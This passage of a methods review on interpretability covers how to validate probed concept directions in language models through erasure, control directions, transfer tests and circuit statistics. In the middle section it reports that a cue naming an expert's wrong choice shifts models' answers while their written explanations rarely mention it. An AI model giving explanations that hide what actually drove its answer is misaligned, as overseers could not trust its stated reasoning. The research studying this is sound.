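Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their ablation procedure precisely. Grant and colleagues ask them to report how far an intervention moves the model from its natural states, and to test it in different contexts. For a concept direction, another team would need to know:

- how the researchers found the direction, including the prompts, the layer, the token, and whether they read the stream before or after normalisation;
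- which units they ablated, and whether each ablation reached all later components or only some;
- whether they replaced the whole output or only its projection, and, for a projection, the vector and the value they set it to;
- the replacement itself: for a mean, the prompts, their number and whether each token position had its own average; for resampling, how they drew the replacement prompts and how many times; for optimal ablation, the loss and the prompts used for fitting;
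- the token positions they ablated, the components they left on in every run, and which later components they re-ran;
- the readout with everything intact, with everything ablated and with the chosen set ablated or kept, in raw units as well as ratios, with the spread across prompts;
- how many random control sets they used and how they matched them to the chosen set.

Reporting the same test with both zeros and a concept-absent mean takes little extra work, since only the replacement vector changes. If the gap between concept-present and concept-absent prompts shrinks much more with zeros, later layers probably rely on something that the component writes on every prompt. If the gap shrinks about equally with both, the result is less likely to depend on the replacement.

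## What counts as a successful explanation of a probed direction?

The tests so far identify which components write a concept direction, but they don't check the direction itself. A direction that predicts a concept's labels may be tracking something else, or the model may compute it and never use it. Accurately identifying the components that write such a direction would explain very little about the model, so researchers need to check the direction before they credit any component with writing it.

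### Reading a concept that the model doesn't need

Researchers usually judge a probe by how well it predicts labels on new examples. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that predictive accuracy can't show what the score measures. Reviewers who like a restaurant's food often like its service too, so a probe for praise of the service may partly respond to praise of the food and still get most labels right. Rewriting only the comments on the food separates the two, because a valid score for service should barely change.

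*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, and that later layers may not use what the probe detects. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an older safeguard against memorisation, the control task. Researchers give each word a random label and train a probe to predict it. If this probe does nearly as well as the concept probe, the concept probe may just have memorised words.

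Neither safeguard shows whether the model needs the information. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, gave the open model Qwen3.6-27B short passages in one of twenty languages and a table pairing four languages with symbols. Some prompts asked which language the passage was in, some asked for the symbol paired with that language, and some asked only whether the passage contained a question mark. A single linear probe, fitted to all the prompt types together, identified the language in 80.8 per cent of the prompts that asked for it. It also identified the language in 57.5 per cent of the question-mark prompts, where the task did not require it, compared with 9 per cent for shuffled labels.

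### Erasing the direction

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by erasing it from the residual stream and running the remaining layers. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues erased directions found by probes and measured how much the model's performance fell.

Experiments that a researcher posted on a forum in 2026 support doing this routinely. They covered refusal and sycophancy in four families of open models, with directions from both probes and differences of means. Most of the directions classified new prompts well, and pushing the activations along them changed the behaviour, but erasing them changed it less reliably. In Llama-3, erasing the difference of means for sycophancy reduced sycophancy, but erasing the probe's direction had no effect. In Gemma-2, erasing the difference of means for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points.

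The proposed explanation is that the difference of means included unrelated differences between the groups, so erasing it removed mostly those and left the part that drives refusal. When the experimenter removed the largest source of variation within the groups and recomputed the direction for Gemma-2, erasing the new direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. The study is small and informal, and its rule for choosing between the two versions has a threshold fitted to the same data. Still, it shows that a direction's success at both detection and steering doesn't establish that the model uses it.

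If behaviour doesn't change after erasure, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the concept along several directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) proposes training a probe, erasing its direction, and repeating on what is left until no linear probe beats chance. All of these directions are then erased while the model runs. In one model, on a parity task (odd or even), 23 directions had to be erased before a fresh probe fell to 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5. Erasing them did not reduce the model's performance, so it was not relying on that readable information. In two models with 130 and 160 million parameters, the same procedure removed most of the performance on the parity task. The method can be impractical, since only 4 of 16 cases reached chance before the limit of 100 directions.

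### How much a control direction has to match

Mazaheri's study includes one of the more carefully controlled erasures. He copied the residual stream at the end of one prompt into a second prompt whose passage was in another language. The model then often gave the symbol that the second prompt's table assigned to the first prompt's language. That symbol appeared nowhere in the first prompt, so the model must have combined the language from the first prompt with the table in the second.

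He then erased the direction for the imported language from the copied vectors at layer 39. The rate of these answers fell by 0.113 to 0.193, depending on how he paired the prompts. Erasing a random direction, scaled to remove the same amount of activation, changed the rate by −0.013 to 0.007. Erasing the directions for other languages had an average effect near zero, and the one with the largest effect, out of twenty, lowered the rate by 0.014 to 0.042. The language directions overlap substantially, so he also erased only the part of the imported language's direction that is orthogonal to all the others, and the effect was just as large.

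At least half of the imported effect remained, so the model also used something outside this direction. Mazaheri calculated the direction instead of training a probe. He started from the vector for the language's name in the model's vocabulary and traced it back to layer 39 through an averaged linear approximation of the later layers. This ties the direction to words the model could output, so a probe's direction for the same concept might do better or worse.

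A random direction can be too weak a control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, although their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. He asked whether the computation behind the explanations still used the cue.

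In Llama-3.2-3B, he found directions that recovered the cued option almost perfectly on held-out questions (R² of 0.95). Erasing them shifted the prediction of the explanation's first word by 0.28 per cent as much as changing the cue did. This effect was tiny, but reliably larger than that of random directions drawn to match the spread of the activations. He then ran the same fitting procedure with the cue labels scrambled. The resulting directions, fitted without information about the cue, reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The result therefore failed the rule he had fixed in advance, which required the upper confidence limit on this share to be below 50 per cent. Mazaheri's other-language directions guard against a similar problem, since the same method produces them for a different concept.

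Erasing two directions of equal length can also change the activation by very different amounts, because erasure removes however much of the activation lies along each. In Llama-3.2-3B the scrambled edits were about the same size as the real ones, which makes the failure convincing. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the rule on a different test, in which Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue's projection instead of erasing it. But the real edits in that test were about three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the random ones. He reports the pass but says this imbalance prevents a clean causal reading.

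Even when a direction passes a causal test, the parts of the model most aligned with it may not be the ones that matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that erasing a truthfulness direction changed a model's answers on 18.1 per cent of statements. Erasing the 16 sparse autoencoder features most aligned with the direction changed 6.8 per cent, and erasing 16 random features changed 0.7 per cent. Erasing the best set of 16, chosen for both alignment and a large gradient (a strong effect of small changes in the feature on the output), changed 12.1 per cent. Features chosen by alignment alone, which is how a cosine score ranks heads, therefore accounted for only about a third of the direction's effect.

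### Four kinds of evidence about a component

Suppose the direction has passed. A researcher might then say that a particular head "represents" the concept or "carries" it to later layers, which claims more than that the head writes along the direction. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence for such claims:

- Selective necessity: removing the head damages one kind of task more than others.
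- Decodability: a probe can read the task from the head's output.
- Ablation reversal: after the head is gone, putting its original output back in the same prompt repairs the damage.
- Cross-prompt transfer: moving the head's output into a different prompt brings the head's supposed content with it.

He tested heads in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. One head in Qwen2.5-7B looked like a good candidate for carrying the operation "add" in clock-time problems. Removing a set of five heads that included it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cut the probability to about 15 per cent of its former value. The largest drop in log-probability on any other kind of problem was 0.486. Probes could read task information from the set, and restoring the candidate head's output on the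 prompt's tokens reversed 82 per cent of the damage.

Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying the output from another prompt with the *same* operation raised it more, by 1.338, so the head was moving general context between prompts and nothing specific to addition. The head is also in the model's first layer, where it can read little except the words of the prompt, so it would be an unlikely place to find a finished decision about which operation to perform.

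The other prompt-side heads in his table also failed:

| Model and task | Share of damage repaired in the same prompt | Result of moving the output to another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.82 | +1.209, but +1.338 with the same operation |
| Llama, digits | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |

Quirke uses three controls to interpret a transfer. Copying from a prompt with the same operation shows how much any similar prompt would move the answer. Copying from a prompt with a different operation but the same answer shows whether the head only carries the answer. A random change of the same size shows the effect of any disturbance of that size. He also requires the model's answer to change, because probabilities can shift without changing the answer.

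A test that always fails may be insensitive, so he looked for cases where transfer ought to work. Adding a known task vector to Qwen raised its success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 on prompts that left the task open, but it never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a transferred direction did override the instruction, raising the rate from 0.04 to 0.94. The best random control reached 0.33. This worked in only one of three training runs, because the other two never formed a suitable direction. Neither positive result involves moving a head's output in a real model, so the negative results don't rule out transferable states there.

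The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task. Quirke also chose the heads by the damage their removal caused, not by a probe's attribution score. His results therefore give little evidence about how often high-scoring heads would pass, but they do show that removal, probing and repair in the same prompt can all succeed when a head does something much less specific than its label suggests.

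### Statistical tests for a set of components

To judge a whole set of components, researchers need a rule for how good a result has to be. In an early attempt, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual criteria into three strict tests. They applied these to six published circuits, two of which researchers had built by compiling a known program into the model.

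| Test | What has to hold | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are equally likely to score higher on any prompt | The two compiled circuits |
| Independence | Once the circuit is removed, the scores of the remaining model are unrelated to those of the full model | The compiled circuits and one for continuing repeated sequences |
| Minimality | Removing any connection matters more than removing a random connection added to the circuit | Those three and one for completing Python documentation |

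The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small passed none of the tests, and neither did a circuit for choosing a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections from the name circuit and about half from the year circuit without much change in how closely each circuit matched the model.

Because the strict tests are so demanding, Shi and colleagues added two that compare a circuit with 100 random ones. To pass the sufficiency version, a circuit has to match the model more closely than at least 90 per cent of random circuits, with 95 per cent confidence, which means beating at least 96 of the 100. The name and year circuits beat random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. For the removal version, they replaced the removed outputs with outputs from a corrupted prompt, and removing the name or year circuit did more harm than removing the entire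 model. One possible reason is that a fully replaced model processes the corrupted prompt normally, while a partly replaced one mixes two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that removal alone can't establish the quality of a circuit.

The strict equivalence and independence tests are easier to pass with a small sample, because a circuit passes if the test fails to detect a difference. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

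Eftekharizadeh's standard requires a power check, because a weak result could otherwise mean either that the effect is distributed over many components or that the measurement was too noisy to tell. To claim that a few components carry an effect, researchers compare this top set with random sets matched on layer and type. Before they interpret the comparison, two ratios must meet his threshold of 2.0 on a separate group of prompts: the size of the effect to its spread, and the effect of the top set to that of the random sets.

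In an early experiment with a different cue, 24 of 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the cue's effect on the model's answer, 2.85 times as much as matched random sets did. When the researcher looked for components that carried the cue into the explanation, the ratio was 2.42 on one group of prompts, a result many researchers would have reported. On the prompts set aside for the power check, the ratio was 1.85 and the effect was only 0.57 times its spread. He therefore records the claim as "not established". The claim could still be true, because the cue could act through components or layers that the test didn't cover.

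Eftekharizadeh argues that the random sets should also match the chosen set in general importance, but he matched them only on layer and type. For five heads credited with writing "French", a stricter control would be other heads in the same layers whose ablation hurts performance on English prompts as much.

Fixing the rules in advance also protects against lucky samples. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the trial-run prompts, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the final test prompts, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero. Mazaheri found similar instability when he changed only which prompts he paired. Depending on the pairing, 21, 19, 15 or 23 of the 42 components had a significant effect, and only 14 had one every time. Most of the unstable components were individual heads.

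### Many circuits for one mechanism

A set of components can pass every test without being the only set that would. Makou and colleagues ran three independent searches for each model and word-frequency band, which produced 75 circuits. Every circuit did better than 100 random circuits of the same size. Removing a circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 0 in 69 cases and to at most 0.44 per cent in the rest, which are excellent results by the usual standards of necessity.

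In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three searches for the same kind of text. But when Makou and colleagues tested a circuit from one search on data from another, its accuracy stayed within 2 per cent of its original value. Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common ones. In all the models except the smallest, connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of text accounted for almost all of the circuits' accuracy.

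A removal test can't choose between these circuits, because removing any set that contains enough of the shared core stops the behaviour. The connections outside the core may be useful without being essential, and the search algorithm keeps different ones depending on small differences in the sample. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about 5 points. To check that their method can detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and found that the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and performance.

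They studied a copying task, so it's unclear how much of this carries over to concept directions. The refusal experiments suggest some of it does, since repeated searches there also found a shared core but differed in the rest. In networks small enough to enumerate every candidate, Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that made no errors, and several valid interpretations for each.

### Four standards of success

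Researchers disagree about how much an explanation has to achieve, and the disagreement is partly about what they want it for.

The least demanding standard is that an explanation reproduce the probe's readout. Palit and colleagues use this standard when they treat the probe's score as the thing to explain, and the emotion and knowledge-refusal studies used it in practice by measuring projections. The projection is easy to measure, is sensitive to small changes, and is the right quantity for explaining why a monitor flagged a text. It also works for a concept that the model represents but doesn't act on, like the toxicity in a neutral harassment report. But it is weak evidence about whether the model uses the direction. In Mazaheri's experiment, copying the whole residual stream at layer 39, only the attention sublayer's output, or only one head's output moved a readout of the language by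 nearly the same amount (1.63 to 1.83 on a logarithmic scale). However, copying the whole stream moved the model's preference for the matching answer by 2.56, while each of the other two copies moved it by less than 0.5.

Others want the explanation to reproduce the behaviour. The equivalence test of Shi and colleagues checks for this, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* proposes checking whether a circuit picks the same answers as the model. Siu and colleagues measured refusals for the same reason. Measuring behaviour gives the most direct evidence of practical importance, but it needs many more prompts and often a second model to judge the replies, and the outcome can be too coarse to show a real effect. In one of Eftekharizadeh's models, 1,126 of 1,164 comparisons of the written explanation gave an effect of exactly zero because the intervention hadn't changed any words. He and Mazaheri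 also measured continuous changes in probability, and Mazaheri found that the attention output that flipped only 1 answer in 80 still shifted the probabilities.

A third view is that a good explanation predicts the results of interventions nobody has run yet. Quirke's transfer test is one example, since a head that carries "add" should make a subtraction prompt behave like an addition prompt. Another is the dose experiment of Ahmad and colleagues, who predicted results at doses they hadn't used for fitting. This standard is harder to pass by accident, because an explanation can fit the original experiments and still fail it. It takes more design work than computation, because every prediction needs matched prompts, controls and a case where the effect is known to exist. Without such a case, a failed prediction could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the test is insensitive.

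The most ambitious standard is uniqueness, meaning that no other set of components would do as well. Few researchers defend this standard explicitly, but Makou and colleagues argue that many assume it when they write about "the" circuit for a task and publish the output of a single search. Proving uniqueness would require checking every alternative, which is feasible only in toy networks. Even 75 repeated searches took Makou and colleagues about 736 hours of GPU time. A realistic substitute is stability, where researchers claim only the components that recur across searches.

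A claim that certain components write a direction should be judged by the readout, provided that later components can respond to the intervention. A claim about behaviour, such as refusal or replying in French, also needs a behavioural test. Neither claim requires proof that the set of components is unique, but a researcher who names five particular heads should have run the search at least twice.

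The claims below are ordered roughly from the weakest to the most specific. Establishing one doesn't guarantee the next, and not every project needs all of them. For example, someone explaining a monitor's score can leave out the third, since the monitor computes that score whether or not the model uses the direction.

| | Claim | Evidence it needs | What else could explain the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
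| 1 | A probe can read the concept at this layer | Accuracy on new examples, far above that of a probe trained on shuffled labels | Memorised words, if the new examples share them |
| 2 | The score tracks this concept | The score changes when someone edits the concept in the text, and not when they edit something that usually accompanies it | An accompanying attribute that nobody edited |
| 3 | The model uses the direction | Erasing it changes behaviour more than erasing random, other-concept and scrambled-label directions, with edits of similar size | An attribute mixed into the direction |
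| 4 | These components are necessary for the direction's value | The projection falls when researchers ablate them and re-run later components, by more than with matched random sets, after a power check | Components that matter for all text |
| 5 | These components are sufficient for it | On new prompts, the gap between concept-present and concept-absent projections survives when only they are running | Early layers that researchers left on |
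| 6 | These components, and not others, form the explanation | Repeated searches return the same core | A search method that always prefers the same one of several equivalent sets |
| 7 | They drive the behaviour through the direction | Ablating them changes the behaviour, and restoring only what they write along the direction repairs most of the change | Another signal that overlaps with the direction |
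| 8 | Their output carries the concept from one prompt to another | Moving it into a matched prompt changes the answer more than moving output from prompts with the same concept or the same answer | Context that the controls didn't match |
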